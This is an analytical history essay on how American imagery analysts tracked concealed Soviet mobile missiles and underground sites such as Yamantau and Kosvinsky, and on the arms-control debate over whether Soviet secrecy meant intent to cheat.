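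Analysts therefore counted garages. NPIC's *Soviet Mobile Missile Activity 1 October–31 December 1984 Summary Report 26* (1985) describes a newly completed base at Yoshkar-Ola, east of Moscow, with nine single-bay garages, three seven-bay garages and a command area. If each single-bay garage was for one launcher, the base could house nine. But a garage count gives only a base's capacity, and a closed garage doesn't show which missile it is for. The command area looked just like those at bases for the intermediate-range SS-20, but the analysts thought the base was probably for the SS-25, a new ICBM. Nearby, workers were building a shed where crews could move missile equipment from trains to lorries out of sight.

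The Soviets were also testing a missile train for another new ICBM, the SS-24. Analysts picked out what was probably its command wagon by a roof recess about 3 metres square, which seemed to hold a retractable aerial. But they could not tell where the Soviets had launched the four SS-24s tested in the last quarter of 1984, or whether any had come from a train.

### The SS-16 and the SS-20

The SS-16 was a three-stage, solid-fuelled ICBM, and the SS-20 used its first two stages. The SS-20's range was too short for SALT to limit it, but the Heritage Foundation warned in 1978 that the Soviets could give it intercontinental range by lightening its payload or adding another stage. A hidden stock of third stages might therefore have turned SS-20s into ICBMs in a crisis. American analysts believed that the Soviets had tested the SS-20 with some 2,000 pounds (about 900 kilograms) of ballast, which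 they could replace with fuel.

SALT II dealt with this by banning the SS-16. The Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy the missile, and in particular not to produce its third stage. It also agreed not to convert launchers for shorter-range missiles into ICBM launchers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), a critique of the Reagan administration's accusations, called the ban on testing the most important of these concessions. The third stage had failed repeatedly in flight, and Soviet engineers could hardly perfect it without more tests. Flight tests are also far easier to detect than rocket stages in a warehouse.

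The Soviets kept the missiles they had already built for the test programme. The Federation gave estimates of between 40 and 200 missiles, thought the true number was probably closer to 40, and said they were stored in a warehouse at Plesetsk. A few mobile launchers that could fire them were also at the range. On this account, the dispute was about whether stored missiles with launchers nearby counted as a deployment.

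### A "probable violation"

In a January 1984 report to Congress on Soviet compliance with arms agreements, the White House (1984) called the evidence on the SS-16 "somewhat ambiguous" and said it could not reach a definitive conclusion, but judged the activities at Plesetsk a "probable violation". It divided the charge into two periods. Before 1981, while SALT II awaited ratification, the Soviet Union had a legal duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. After the United States decided not to ratify, only a political commitment remained. The White House's *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a secret directive of February 1985, repeated the finding and its caveats, and added that the activity was in four areas "historically associated with the SS-16".

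These were presumably the four mobile ICBM bases at Plesetsk that NPIC was watching. In the last three months of 1984, its analysts saw all four bases and all 42 prepared launch positions at least once. Crews were clearing snow and maintaining the buildings, and the analysts occasionally saw vehicle tracks or people. Someone had also cleared rectangles in front of three launch positions. But the analysts identified no missile vehicles at any base. The snow clearing is good evidence that the bases were in use, but it cannot show whether the garages held SS-16s, equipment for another missile, or nothing.

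The Federation of American Scientists thought the evidence too thin to justify the charge that the Soviet Union had deployed mobile SS-16 missiles. Richard Perle, a senior Defense Department official, said in 1982 that a claim of deployment went "beyond the evidence available to us". In March 1983 the department told a senator that it did not believe mobile SS-16s were operational at Plesetsk. The Federation knew of nothing that had changed since then, and it doubted that a missile untested since 1975 was of much use to Soviet planners. But its analysts worked from published sources and could not weigh secret photography of the bases. The missile's poor record also doesn't settle the legal question, because SALT II banned the SS-16 regardless of its reliability.

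Some in Congress went much further than the White House. One senator placed a list of alleged Soviet violations in the Congressional Record, including the "covert deployment" of 100 to 200 SS-16s at Plesetsk. The upper figure matches the highest estimate of missiles in storage, so whoever compiled the list may have counted every stored missile as deployed.

Soviet officials denied the charges in general terms. According to a second White House directive of the same title, from December 1985, they continued to claim complete compliance with their arms-control commitments. In the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact*, Foreign Ministry spokesman Vladimir Lomeiko denied that any deployment breached the treaty, though he was answering a charge about the SS-25. Gertz (1986), a press article based on a secret American report, also mentioned a Soviet statement that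 the forces had orders not to conceal launchers.

The same article reported that by then the Soviets were probably removing the SS-16 equipment from Plesetsk. Accounts published in Russia since the Cold War say that regiments armed with the SS-16 went on duty there in 1976. If they are right, the missile was in service three years before the Soviet Union promised not to deploy it, and American officials had good reason to suspect the bases they had identified, even though they could not see what was inside.

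### Melted snow and a camouflaged van

The American case was stronger on the SS-25. In the December 1985 directive, the administration judged that the Soviets had broken SALT II's rule against concealing the link between a missile and its launcher during testing. NPIC had counted 15 SS-25 test flights between February 1983 and the end of 1984, but its analysts had still not identified the launcher or the missile's canister. They blamed effective camouflage and concealment.

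In the 1970s, analysts had identified the canisters of the SS-16, SS-17, SS-19 and SS-20 before the first test flight or within four months of it, and the SS-18's seven months after it. By the end of 1984, they had still not identified the SS-25's canister after 22 months of looking, or the SS-24's after 26. American cameras had improved in the meantime, so the Soviets had evidently become better at hiding equipment on their test ranges.

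Even so, the analysts worked out a good deal. Before one SS-25 launch, they saw that much of the snow on the front part of a garage roof had melted, which suggested that a launcher was inside. A long van under winter camouflage stood in front, connected to the garage by a cable. When the Soviets later fired two SS-25s on the same day, the analysts found no burn marks in the snow at either launch site. But one site had a bare patch in front of the garage, about where the van had stood before. They concluded that the crew had probably fired the missile from inside the garage. Camouflage hid the vehicles' shape, but not their heat or the space they took up in the snow.

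### Dummies and the inflatable submarine

The crew of a dummy launcher, by contrast, has to create these traces. An inflatable lorry weighs too little to leave deep ruts, and it needs no fuel, cables or guards. If it stands in a field all winter and nobody clears a path to it, an analyst can become suspicious even without a sharp picture.

Soviet officers had been writing about dummy missile sites since 1961, but it is harder to establish what anyone built. Mihalka (1982), in *Soviet Strategic Deception, 1955-1981*, quotes Ladislav Bittman, whom he describes as a former head of Czechoslovakia's disinformation section. Bittman wrote that in 1963 the Czechoslovak general staff began a long operation to mislead NATO about the strength of its army. It planted false information in the press and with hundreds of double agents, and paid for "deceptive missile ramps" and false troop movements to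 support the story. Bittman's testimony is first-hand, but he did not know whether the operation had worked. NATO had not reacted, and the only sign of success he offered was that the Soviets insisted on continuing.

Mihalka's other example involved real aircraft: at the Aviation Day display of July 1955, Soviet bombers passed the reviewing stand in three flights, 29 planes in all. Later estimates suggest that only ten bombers were operational at the time. Mihalka thought that the Soviets exaggerated their forces when they were weak and played them down when they were strong, but he acknowledged that little evidence tied their strategic weapons directly to a programme of deception.

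SALT gave the Soviets a reason to be careful with dummies. In a war, a dummy launcher is useful because it attracts a warhead meant for a real one. Under a treaty that limits launchers, a convincing dummy might count against its owner's total. Passing off a real launcher as a dummy or a training model would be more useful. Analysts faced this ambiguity at Plesetsk, where NPIC saw an object on a lorry that might have been a cover or a training device.

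The best-known anecdote about Soviet decoys is that the navy moored inflatable submarines in its harbours to fool American satellites. No official report, dated photograph or named witness has come to light to support it. The story may owe something to the inflatable models of land equipment that Soviet forces did use, which the air-defence general Sozinov called standard issue in 1966. Russia kept ordering such models after the Soviet Union collapsed. According to Discover's *Russia's Inflatable Potemkin Military*, a Russian balloon maker was supplying the defence ministry with full-size models, none of them submarines, that imitate real vehicles in radar, thermal and near-infrared pictures.

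Russian decoy submarines are well documented, but they date from after Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The first were only painted outlines. Militarnyi's *Russians draw outlines of submarines in the port of Novorossiysk* reproduces a satellite picture of one on a pier, released by the British Ministry of Defence. Forces News reported that a real Kilo-class submarine was in port beside a painted one, which made the two easy to compare. A painting has no height, so it casts no shadow and does not shift between the two pictures of a stereo pair.

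A later decoy submarine had a false conning tower, which would cast a shadow. But according to The War Zone's *Submarine Decoy Appears On Russian Naval Base Pier*, flat silhouettes would be unlikely to confuse an infrared sensor of the kind that guides some cruise missiles in their final approach. Airfield crews have taken more care to copy routine practice. They put tyres on the wings of dummy aircraft because they had been putting them on real ones.

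### Opening the garage roofs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the SS-20 and all other American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union could keep the SS-25 because its range was longer. But the two missiles looked partly alike and used similar bases, so the Soviets might have hidden banned SS-20s among permitted SS-25s.

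Article XII of the treaty therefore let each side ask the other to display the launchers at a base for road-mobile ICBMs. Within six hours of a request, the crews had to open the roofs of all the launcher garages and bring every missile into the open on its launcher, without concealment. Everything had to stay on display until twelve hours after the request. Each side could make six requests a year, for one base at a time. The arrangement would end after three years, or sooner if a treaty on strategic weapons replaced it.

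This reversed the watched side's timing advantage. A country making a request knew when its own satellites would pass, so it could time the request to have one pass during the display period. The display also gave analysts a complete count at one base at one time, so they no longer had to add up partial sightings from different weeks. But it could not reveal a launcher that the Soviets had never brought to the base.

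START I, the strategic arms treaty of 1991, extended the idea. Each side could request seven displays a year of road-mobile launchers, missile trains or heavy bombers. A request for road-mobile launchers could cover up to 10 percent of the other side's total, all within one ICBM base. Within twelve hours of the request, crews had to open the shelter roofs and move the launchers at least halfway outside. They had to leave them there until eighteen hours after the request. Missile train crews had to bring the whole train out of its shed.

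The treaty also formalised the analysts' practice of counting garages. When not on exercises or other permitted movements, road-mobile launchers had to stay in "restricted areas" of no more than 5 square kilometres, with at most ten launchers in each. The garages there could not have room for more launchers than the owner had declared. The two governments exchanged data on the numbers and locations of their weapons, updated it every six months, and let inspectors visit to check it. START I still allowed crews to use camouflage at ICBM bases and in the areas where launchers dispersed, because mobile missiles have to hide from an attacker to survive. The displays and inspections made it possible to count the launchers without giving up that protection.

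This kind of cooperation worked well under the INF Treaty. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) lists 654 SS-20 missiles and 509 launchers among the weapons that the Soviet Union eliminated by May 1991. The Soviets made some errors in their first declarations and corrected them in 1988. Two shorter-range missiles turned up at a base from which the Soviets should already have removed them. In March 1990 the Soviets refused for ten days to let inspectors X-ray missiles leaving the factory at Votkinsk, until the Americans changed their procedures. Hafemeister, who had worked on arms-control treaties for the Senate, considered none of these violations militarily significant.

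The most serious gap was in Eastern Europe. In early 1990 East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23s, a shorter-range missile that the treaty banned. The United States had not known about these missiles, although its satellites had been photographing Eastern Europe for years. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had SS-23s too, and the Soviet Union had declared none of the three countries' 72 missiles. It had eliminated 239 of its own, so the undeclared missiles made up nearly a quarter of the combined total. The Soviet Union said it had transferred them before the treaty came into force, and none of the three countries was a party to the treaty. The US government concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith.

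## Yamantau and Kosvinsky: underground sites seen but not explained

Soviet crews began digging a large complex under Mount Yamantau, in the southern Urals, in the late 1970s. A few years later they started another under Mount Kosvinsky, about 590 kilometres to the north. American officials knew of both. A missile crew can open a garage roof so that a satellite can count what is inside, but a complex under a mountain cannot be opened to view in this way. There is now strong evidence that Kosvinsky is a nuclear command post, but outsiders can still only guess at Yamantau's purpose.

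### What a tunnel leaves on the surface

A tunnel needs an entrance, or portal, and a road or railway to reach it. A road that ends at a hillside is the same kind of clue as the dead-end forest roads that worried Soviet camouflage officers in the 1960s. Builders can put a roof over the portal, but the road still leads to it. Several portals far apart suggest a complex designed to survive an attack, because the people inside would need another way out if a bomb blocked one.

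If the tunnel is level, an analyst can estimate how much rock lies above it. Under a 20-degree slope, a level tunnel has 300 metres of rock above it at about 820 metres from the portal (300/tan 20°). If the tunnel runs downhill or ends in a shaft, the rooms may be much deeper, and photographs of the surface won't show this.

Drills, fans and lights need a power line and a substation. Fresh air has to come in through shafts or portals, and warm exhaust air can melt the snow around a vent, as it apparently did at a silo site in the 1960s. The builders need housing, and so do the guards and staff who follow them.

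A mine has many of the same features as a bunker, but pictures taken over several years can distinguish them. A working mine keeps producing ore and waste, and loaded trains or lorries keep leaving. At a bunker, the heap of broken rock stops growing when the digging ends, but the guards stay. The pictures can therefore rule out a mine, but they don't show whether the tunnels hold a headquarters, a shelter or a warehouse.

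Analysts usually needed some other knowledge of a site to explain what was being dug there. In January 1984, the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *New Construction, Perkhushkovo Strategic Rocket Forces National Command Control Bunker, USSR* described digging near Moscow. Analysts could name the site so exactly because they had evidently already identified the headquarters there. They would have learned much less from the same kind of digging at a remote mountain with no known occupant.

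### From a heap of rock to a length of tunnel

The heap of excavated rock, or spoil, is the best outside evidence of how much a crew has dug. Broken rock takes up more room than solid rock because of the gaps between the pieces, so a heap of volume *V* came from a hole of volume *V*/*k*, where *k* is the factor by which the rock swelled. A tunnel with cross-sectional area *A* is then *V*/(*kA*) long.

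Suppose an analyst measures a heap 200 metres long and 100 metres wide and estimates its average depth at 9 metres, which gives a volume of 180,000 cubic metres. If the swelling factor is 1.5, the hole is 120,000 cubic metres. A tunnel 8 metres wide and 7.5 metres high has a cross-section of 60 square metres, so a hole of that volume would be 2 kilometres of tunnel.

The heap hides the ground beneath it, so without an older stereo pair of the bare slope, the analyst may know the heap's average depth only to within a couple of metres. With a depth of 7 to 11 metres and a swelling factor of 1.3 to 1.7, the hole could be anywhere from about 82,000 to 169,000 cubic metres, and the tunnel from 1.4 to 2.8 kilometres long. The analyst also cannot see the tunnel's width. If its cross-section could be anything from 30 to 100 square metres, the possible length ranges from 0.8 to 5.6 kilometres. The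 heap could also have come from a few large halls instead of a long tunnel.

The estimate is also a minimum, since a crew can cart rock away, build roads with it or crush it for concrete.

### Yamantau

Yamantau, the highest peak in the southern Urals at 1,640 metres, is in Bashkortostan, about 1,300 kilometres east of Moscow. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American research organisation, dates the start of construction to 1978 and says that work appeared to resume in the 1990s. The nearby town of Mezhgorye dates from 1979. According to Wikiwand's online encyclopaedia article *Mount Yamantau*, it grew out of military garrisons and in 1995 became a closed town, which outsiders need permission to enter. It had about 17,000 inhabitants in 2010, including families, so the figure gives only a rough idea of how many people worked at the mountain.

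The site became widely known on 16 April 1996, when the New York Times reported that Russia was building "a mammoth underground military complex" in the Urals. The Living Moon's *Yamantau Mountain Complex Russia* reproduces the opening of the article, which relied on Western officials and Russian witnesses. A summary by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, mentions a railway, a highway and thousands of workers. The American specialists behind the story knew a good deal about the transport links but very little about the complex itself, which they thought could be anything from a nuclear command post to a secret production plant.

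Published estimates of its size are hard to believe without qualification. Dagens' *Beneath the Urals*, a recent retelling, reports that General Eugene Habiger, a former head of US Strategic Command, described a complex of millions of square metres whose purpose was unknown. Rambler's *Ямантау*, a popular Russian article, gives up to 400 square miles, or about 1,000 square kilometres. The spoil calculation can be used to check both. Each million square metres of floor with 5-metre ceilings means digging out 5 million cubic metres of rock. With a swelling factor of 1.5, the spoil would cover half a square kilometre to a depth of 15 metres. That would be an enormous project, but possible over two decades. Even if crews had dug out only 1 percent of the area Rambler gives, the spoil would cover more than five square kilometres at the same depth. Rambler's figure may instead describe the closed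 zone around the mountain.

Russian officials gave several explanations, which Wikiwand lists as a mine, a store for national treasures, a food store and a bunker for leaders in a nuclear war. Some of these are compatible, since a shelter needs food and its builders might use mining equipment. But in 1996 the Defence Ministry replied that it did not tell foreign media about facilities it was building for Russia's security. The following year, a finding attached to the annual American defence bill accused Russia of a "deception and denial policy" about the mountain.

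The missile forces denied any part in it. *Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD)*, a digest of press reports, lists an Interfax story of 18 April 1996 in which their commander said that nobody was building a nuclear bunker near Yamantau. Jamestown quotes a senior officer of the same forces as saying that they were not building, extending or modernising "any site in the Urals". This is hard to reconcile with Kosvinsky, which was only then nearing completion. The officer may have meant only that the missile forces were not doing the building themselves, which would leave open the possibility that another ministry or service was at work at Yamantau.

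Of the proposed uses, a leadership shelter has the most support, though most of that support comes from comparison with other sites. The Soviet Union had a long programme of building such shelters, which Russia continued. In March 1997 a secret CIA report described bunkers and underground railways meant to help Moscow's leaders survive a nuclear attack. According to *News and Views*, which summarises Bill Gertz's Washington Times article about the report, it called the construction "larger than previously assessed". *Voronovo*, a GlobalSecurity page drawing on the same article, adds that one leaders' bunker, about 70 kilometres south of Moscow, was nearly complete. Yamantau is much further away, at about 1,300 kilometres. An aircraft flying at 800 kilometres an hour would take more than an hour and a half to get there, while a missile, as Rambler points out, arrives in about half an hour.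 The shelter would therefore be useful only to leaders who left Moscow before an attack, or to a reserve group already living at Yamantau.

The case for Yamantau being a command post rests on much the same evidence. The CIA report discussed Yamantau together with Kosvinsky, and the Jamestown Foundation summary calls both command posts. But the specific description it quotes, "nuclear-survivable, strategic command post", applies only to Kosvinsky.

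The storage and production explanations have weaker support. The Living Moon's page, apparently copied from the Federation of American Scientists, places Yamantau near a nuclear weapons plant at Zlatoust-36 and a national weapons store at Yuryuzan. This makes a related store or factory plausible, but the Urals had many military plants, and a shelter could just as easily have been near one. An underground factory would also need regular deliveries and outgoing shipments, which satellites might see over time.

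*The Cold War* includes a 2000 WorldNetDaily article on Yamantau by Kenneth Timmerman, reposted by the forum user bengalraider. The article describes an October 1997 satellite photograph on which the Defense Intelligence Agency had marked signs of excavation and two support towns. If the labels are genuine, they confirm that analysts saw digging and housing, but they do not identify the site's purpose. The CIA declined to comment.

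### Kosvinsky

Kosvinsky is a 1,519-metre mountain near the village of Kytlym, in Sverdlovsk province. Construction of the underground site began in 1982, according to *Для Путина на Урале построили «бункер Судного дня»* (2026), a report by the Belarusian news site Charter97. The Russians did not declare the site finished until 1996, according to The War Zone's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker*. NTI compares it to Raven Rock, the Pentagon's reserve headquarters inside a mountain in Pennsylvania.

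The most detailed evidence appeared on 26 September 2026 in Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026). Danwatch, a Danish investigative outlet, worked on it with The Sunday Times and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group. In 2024 its reporters used scripts and servers in Russia, Kazakhstan and Belarus to copy more than two million military purchasing documents from a public database that the authorities kept trying to restrict. Thousands of orders were for "Object 1335", also called Grot, inside Kosvinsky.

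The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia upgrades secret Ural bunker tied to ‘Dead Hand’ nuclear command system* lists what the Defence Ministry ordered between 2018 and August 2024, including at least 22,000 tonnes of steel, 56,500 tonnes of cement, about 600 kilometres of electric cable, 21 substations and 182 ventilation units. Mint's *Russian president Putin’s secret nuclear command bunker amid tensions with West* gives larger figures, 24,000 tons of steel and 62,000 of cement, which appear to be the same quantities in American short tons. According to the construction records, at least 24 underground spaces are on one compressed-air system. The main entrance is about 2.5 kilometres in a straight line from the emergency exits. One former soldier said staff could travel through the tunnels by bus.

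Per Goltermann, an engineering professor in Denmark, estimated that the cement would make about 150,000 cubic metres of concrete. If the walls, floor and roof are half a metre thick, each metre of the 60-square-metre tunnel in the earlier example needs about 15 cubic metres of concrete, so this amount would line roughly 10 kilometres. The builders may have used much of the concrete for thicker walls, entrances or surface buildings, or to strengthen older tunnels, so we can't infer the length of the complex from this figure. Charter97 makes a more modest comparison, saying the materials would be enough for two large modern Moscow metro stations and the adjoining tunnels.

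The orders also show why spoil heaps give only a minimum estimate of how much rock was dug out. A cubic metre of ordinary concrete contains about 1.8 tonnes of sand and stone, so 150,000 cubic metres would need about 270,000 tonnes. The reporters found orders for only 13,000 tonnes. Unless the reporters missed contracts for the rest, the builders probably crushed rock from the mountain. That would have used 80,000 to 100,000 cubic metres of solid rock, nearly as much as the entire excavation in the worked example, and none of it would be in the heaps.

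The cooling equipment could leave a heat signature. In 2019 the ministry bought refrigeration plant with a combined capacity of about 5 megawatts. Removing that much heat would take about 200 cubic metres of air a second, warmed by 20 degrees, or about 120 litres of water a second, warmed by 10 degrees. The plant may not run at full power, and some of it may be spare, but a steady flow of warm air or water still has to leave the mountain somewhere.

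Satellite pictures showed the outside of the complex. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* mentions large spoil heaps and a new road. Danwatch also identified what looked like six new entrances. According to Novosti's *PLANINA SUDNJEG DANA*, a Serbian press report, builders added new entrances between 2022 and 2025. From these pictures alone, an analyst could have told that the complex was being expanded, but not how many rooms it had or what equipment was going into them.

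One purchasing document describes Object 1335 as a site for control and communications systems, with permanent quarters for personnel on combat duty. The contractors needed licences from the security service for work involving state secrets. Together with the CIA's 1997 description, this is strong evidence that Kosvinsky is a command post.

The retellings are less reliable on details. Several say that more than 300 metres of granite protect the bunker, although geologists describe the mountain as pyroxenite and dunite. *РФ модернизировала советский ядерный контур "Периметр"* (2026), in the Russian history magazine Родина, repeats the main findings but attributes them to Danwatch, so it does not independently confirm them.

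Vladimir Putin may have been referring to Kosvinsky in November 2020, when he said that an "absolutely secure" facility for controlling nuclear forces was almost complete (The Moscow Times, 2020). He did not name the facility, and The War Zone could not tell whether he meant a new bunker or a refurbished one. The Insider says that purchases for Kosvinsky peaked in 2020 and 2021, so if Putin meant Kosvinsky, he was either optimistic or talking about only part of the work. The Kremlin did not answer the reporters' questions in 2026.

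### Perimeter

The 2026 investigation linked Kosvinsky to Perimeter, a Soviet system for transmitting a nuclear launch order after an attack has destroyed the usual communications. Its crews would fire command rockets that broadcast, in flight, the order and the necessary codes to missile units. Western writers often call it "Dead Hand" and describe it as a machine that could start a nuclear strike by itself.

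Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, rejects that description. He told The Insider that Soviet designers had considered letting the command rockets launch automatically if nobody stopped them within a set time, but had dropped the idea because they might be unable to stop the process. In the system they deployed, someone at a central or reserve command post has to order the launch. If the post has lost contact with the country's leader, its officers can order a launch only if the system has detected nuclear explosions on Russian soil and the leader has authorised such retaliation in advance. Such a plan would need a reserve post far from Moscow that could survive an attack.

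The link between Perimeter and Kosvinsky comes from Russian officers. Viktor Khalin, a retired major general who helped create Perimeter and ran its modernisation from 2005 to 2010, wrote in 2022 that work was under way at Object 1335 to put the system's automation on experimental combat duty. A Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023. Both are better sources than the anonymous officials of the 1990s because they name the site, and Khalin ran the modernisation. But they also have some reason to publicise Perimeter, since it works as a deterrent only if the enemy believes in it.

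Khalin went further in 2026, writing that the facility was technically capable of an automatic retaliatory strike. Charter97 and Novosti report that the documents contain no proof that the system has ever worked fully automatically. Podvig's account agrees with the documents, but it is mostly about the Soviet design, so it cannot show what engineers added after 2005.

Podvig and the reporters also disagree about whether Russia has reactivated anything. Danwatch wrote that analysts had believed the bunker dormant for decades. Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear expert at Stanford University, thought the simplest explanation was that the Russians were "putting the Dead Hand back into operation". Podvig replied that they had built the facility but that "nothing was ever deactivated". In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the missile forces, confirmed that Perimeter existed, according to LB.ua's *Медіа*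 (2026). Podvig has the better case, because purchases of cable and steel can show that Russia expanded the bunker but not that the system had been off before.

Perimeter does not depend on this one mountain either. The War Zone says the Soviet Union reportedly first switched it on in 1984, twelve years before Russia declared Kosvinsky finished. Khalin also wrote that the modernised system had mobile command posts and satellite links.

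There is much less reason to connect Yamantau with Perimeter. Rambler's article places Perimeter's control centre in a bunker at Yamantau called Grot, but the purchasing documents use that name for Kosvinsky. Dagens says no confirmed evidence supports the connection. Popular writers have probably confused the two mountains, since they are in the same range and both are secret.

### Lawful under SALT

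Neither complex in itself breached SALT. The agreements set no limit on tunnels, shelters or command posts, so the ban on deliberate concealment did not cover them. The United States had effectively accepted this in 1977, when it closed the case of the Type III-X launch-control silos. A nuclear warhead plant under Yamantau would also have been lawful, because SALT did not limit warhead production. Hidden ICBM launchers or a factory making the banned SS-16 would have breached the agreements.

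The American government did not allege either. In April 1996, the American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that the State Department had said Yamantau was probably for defence and did not violate any US-Russian arms agreement. The spokeswoman, Julie Reside, also said that the Russians had not disclosed the site's purpose. Without knowing the purpose, she could not strictly rule out a violation, but any missiles inside would have needed some way out of the mountain to be launched.

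The argument in Washington was mostly about money. The White House had to certify that Russia was not pursuing military projects beyond its needs before Congress would approve aid. Pentagon spokesman Kenneth Bacon argued that the bunkers were defensive and that money spent on tunnels was not being spent on missiles (U.S. Department of Defense, 1997). "Defensive" is only partly right for a command post like Kosvinsky, which protects its staff but also makes Russia's missiles more useful after an attack. According to Lewis, the Kremlin regards the bunker as stabilising because it gives Russian leaders more confidence and time.

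A visit would settle the main question at Yamantau, since food stores, machine tools and communications equipment look nothing alike. Inspectors would still have to check that their hosts had shown them everything. They could compare the tunnels they had walked through with the spoil outside, the power supply and the number of air shafts, and ask to see every exit.

If Russia kept them out, purchasing records would be the next best evidence. In 2025 Danwatch and Der Spiegel used leaked plans to trace the tunnels between buildings at Russian nuclear bases. The papers were detailed enough to include a sign with rules for shoe care, The Moscow Times (2025) reported. Similar purchasing records for Yamantau might show whether it is a warehouse or a headquarters. If the American government released its imagery reports, they could show when digging began and how big the heaps were.

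At Kosvinsky, the open question is whether the system can launch without a human decision. An inspector would see the same computers and cables either way, because the answer would be in the software and the duty officers' instructions.

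## Did the secrecy show an intent to cheat?

In 1997 Congress accused Russia of deception over Yamantau, continuing an old argument. For twenty years some American officials had taken Soviet secrecy as a sign that Moscow was breaking its arms agreements or preparing to. Others thought the Soviet armed forces routinely hid nearly everything, whether or not a treaty limited it.

### The case for cheating

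In a 1979 article, David Sullivan, a former CIA analyst, argued that Soviet negotiators had deceived the Americans in 1972 about the missile that became the SS-19. The General Advisory Committee on Arms Control and Disarmament, a bipartisan panel that advised the president, later made a much broader accusation. In November 1982, Ronald Reagan asked the committee to review the Soviet record. He received its report in December 1983 and released only a summary ten months later.

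A fuller account was already public in *Soviet arms control violations* (Eder, 1984), a trade newsletter's summary of the committee's briefing, retyped for an online discussion group. According to the newsletter, the committee believed that the Soviet Union had begun a programme to deceive American satellites during the first SALT talks, managed it centrally, and expanded it as the talks went on. The newsletter also reported that crews put SS-16 equipment under roofs when American satellites were near, and that the Soviet Ministry of Defence had a deception department under General Nikolai Ogarkov, who had been the senior officer on the SALT I delegation. The committee concluded that Soviet leaders signed treaties they were "planning to violate".

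Eder's text is a copy of a summary of a briefing, but the White House's *Soviet Camouflage, Concealment and Deception* (1983) supports part of it. In this secret directive, known as NSDD 108, Reagan wrote that the Soviets had set up a directorate for strategic maskirovka and that many parts of their government carried out its orders. He wrote that the programme had had "previously unsuspected success" and was apparently entering an improved phase. Analysts had made many of these discoveries by re-examining years of intelligence. Reagan ordered a central unit of at least ten people to study foreign concealment, and full-time teams at each agency that collected intelligence.

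He was more cautious about arms control than the committee, writing only that the Soviets "may be attempting" to deceive the West about the purpose of such policies. The existence of a directorate is evidence that the Soviets organised their concealment, but not that they meant to cheat. An army that hides everything needs a staff to coordinate the work, and a government that values secrecy might well send the officer in charge to the talks.

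Nine days before Reagan signed the directive, one member of his National Security Council staff recommended Mihalka's article on Soviet strategic deception to another. Mihalka's rule that the Soviets boasted when weak and played down their forces when strong is hard to test, because an analyst can fit almost any boast or denial into it by changing his estimate of Soviet strength at the time.

### What the compliance reports counted

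Between January 1984 and early 1987 Reagan sent Congress five reports on Soviet compliance, four from his administration and one from the committee. The administration graded its findings. In the White House directive accompanying the last report, it found one clear violation of the ABM Treaty, the Krasnoyarsk radar, which Moscow later admitted. It described other activities as a probable violation, a potential violation, ambiguous, or impossible to judge on the evidence.

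It nevertheless warned with each of these findings that the Soviet Union might be preparing a missile defence of its whole territory. Most of the findings could have come from ordinary improvements to Soviet air defences, and weak signs that share an innocent explanation don't add up to strong evidence. The Soviet Union had no such defence when it broke up in 1991.

The committee's totals are also less impressive than they look. According to Time's *A report on arms infractions*, the committee found "material breaches" of half of 26 agreements. The newsletter that Eder copied listed breaches of nine treaties and four oral commitments, thirteen in all, so the committee seems to have reached "half" by counting oral commitments, such as Brezhnev's promise not to deploy more SS-20s.

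It counted 17 breaches, 13 of which began in or after 1972. This could mean that the Soviets became less honest, but by then they also had more agreements to break, and the Americans had better satellites for detecting breaches.

Some of the charges did not involve concealment. Time mentioned an allegation that the Soviets had sent aircraft carriers through the Turkish straits in violation of a 1936 convention, which they could hardly have done in secret. The administration's own list included a careless breach of the 1963 test-ban treaty, in which radioactive material leaked from underground nuclear tests and drifted abroad. Reagan told Congress in his covering letter (Reagan Library, 1984) that no government agency had formally reviewed or approved the committee's methods or conclusions.

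The administration also withdrew one of its own charges, that the Soviets had "likely" exceeded the limit on the size of underground nuclear tests. American scientists estimated the size from the shock waves, which travel more efficiently through the rock at the Soviet test site than through the rock in Nevada. They did not correct enough for the difference, so Soviet explosions looked bigger than they were. Hafemeister, who worked on the problem at the State Department in 1987, recalls that six agencies split evenly over the charge and that Reagan broke the tie. Measurements at the Soviet site in 1988 supported the doubters, and George Bush dropped the charge in 1990. Hafemeister thought politics had influenced the original conclusion, because the finding reduced pressure on the United States to accept a complete test ban.

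The reports still had serious consequences. In May 1986 Reagan decided that the United States would stop observing the SALT limits, and he gave the continuing pattern of Soviet violations as his primary reason.

### The case for habit

The American intelligence agencies considered Soviet motives in their 1965 estimate, before there was any SALT agreement to violate. In the text published by the State Department, they judged that the general secrecy of Soviet society was enough to explain why guards kept local people and foreign attachés away from missile sites. They also saw a military purpose. The Soviets seemed to be hiding the exact locations of their weapons, which an enemy needs to target them, and the weapons' characteristics, which an enemy needs to design countermeasures.

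The agencies also predicted that Soviet leaders might hide more if they came to believe that their deterrent was credible, because they would no longer need to display their missiles and could concentrate on protecting them for retaliation. More concealment during the 1970s would therefore not have surprised the analysts of 1965, with or without a treaty.

They thought that Moscow might cheat by signing an agreement to freeze American forces while secretly building up its own, but that only a change in the strategic balance would justify the risk. If it just wanted more weapons, it could withdraw openly, as it had from the nuclear test moratorium in 1961, although it would almost certainly make secret preparations first. Cheating would be more attractive under very low limits. Ten hidden launchers would add 10 percent to a permitted force of 100, but well under 1 percent to the 1,618 that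 the Americans thought the Soviet Union had in 1972.

Sidney Graybeal, the former American commissioner, argued similarly in testimony to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. A country that cheated would always run some risk of discovery, and secrecy would add expense and delay. Its weapons would also be less reliable, because it could not test them in the best way. Graybeal did not believe the Soviets would enter any agreement they planned to cheat on. He did expect them to press an agreement to its limit, and he called its "spirit" an American invention that meant little to them. Even the Heritage Foundation, which distrusted Moscow far more than he did, found it implausible that the Soviets would risk installing some 150 illegal missiles in the disputed control silos, since the Americans were bound to notice.

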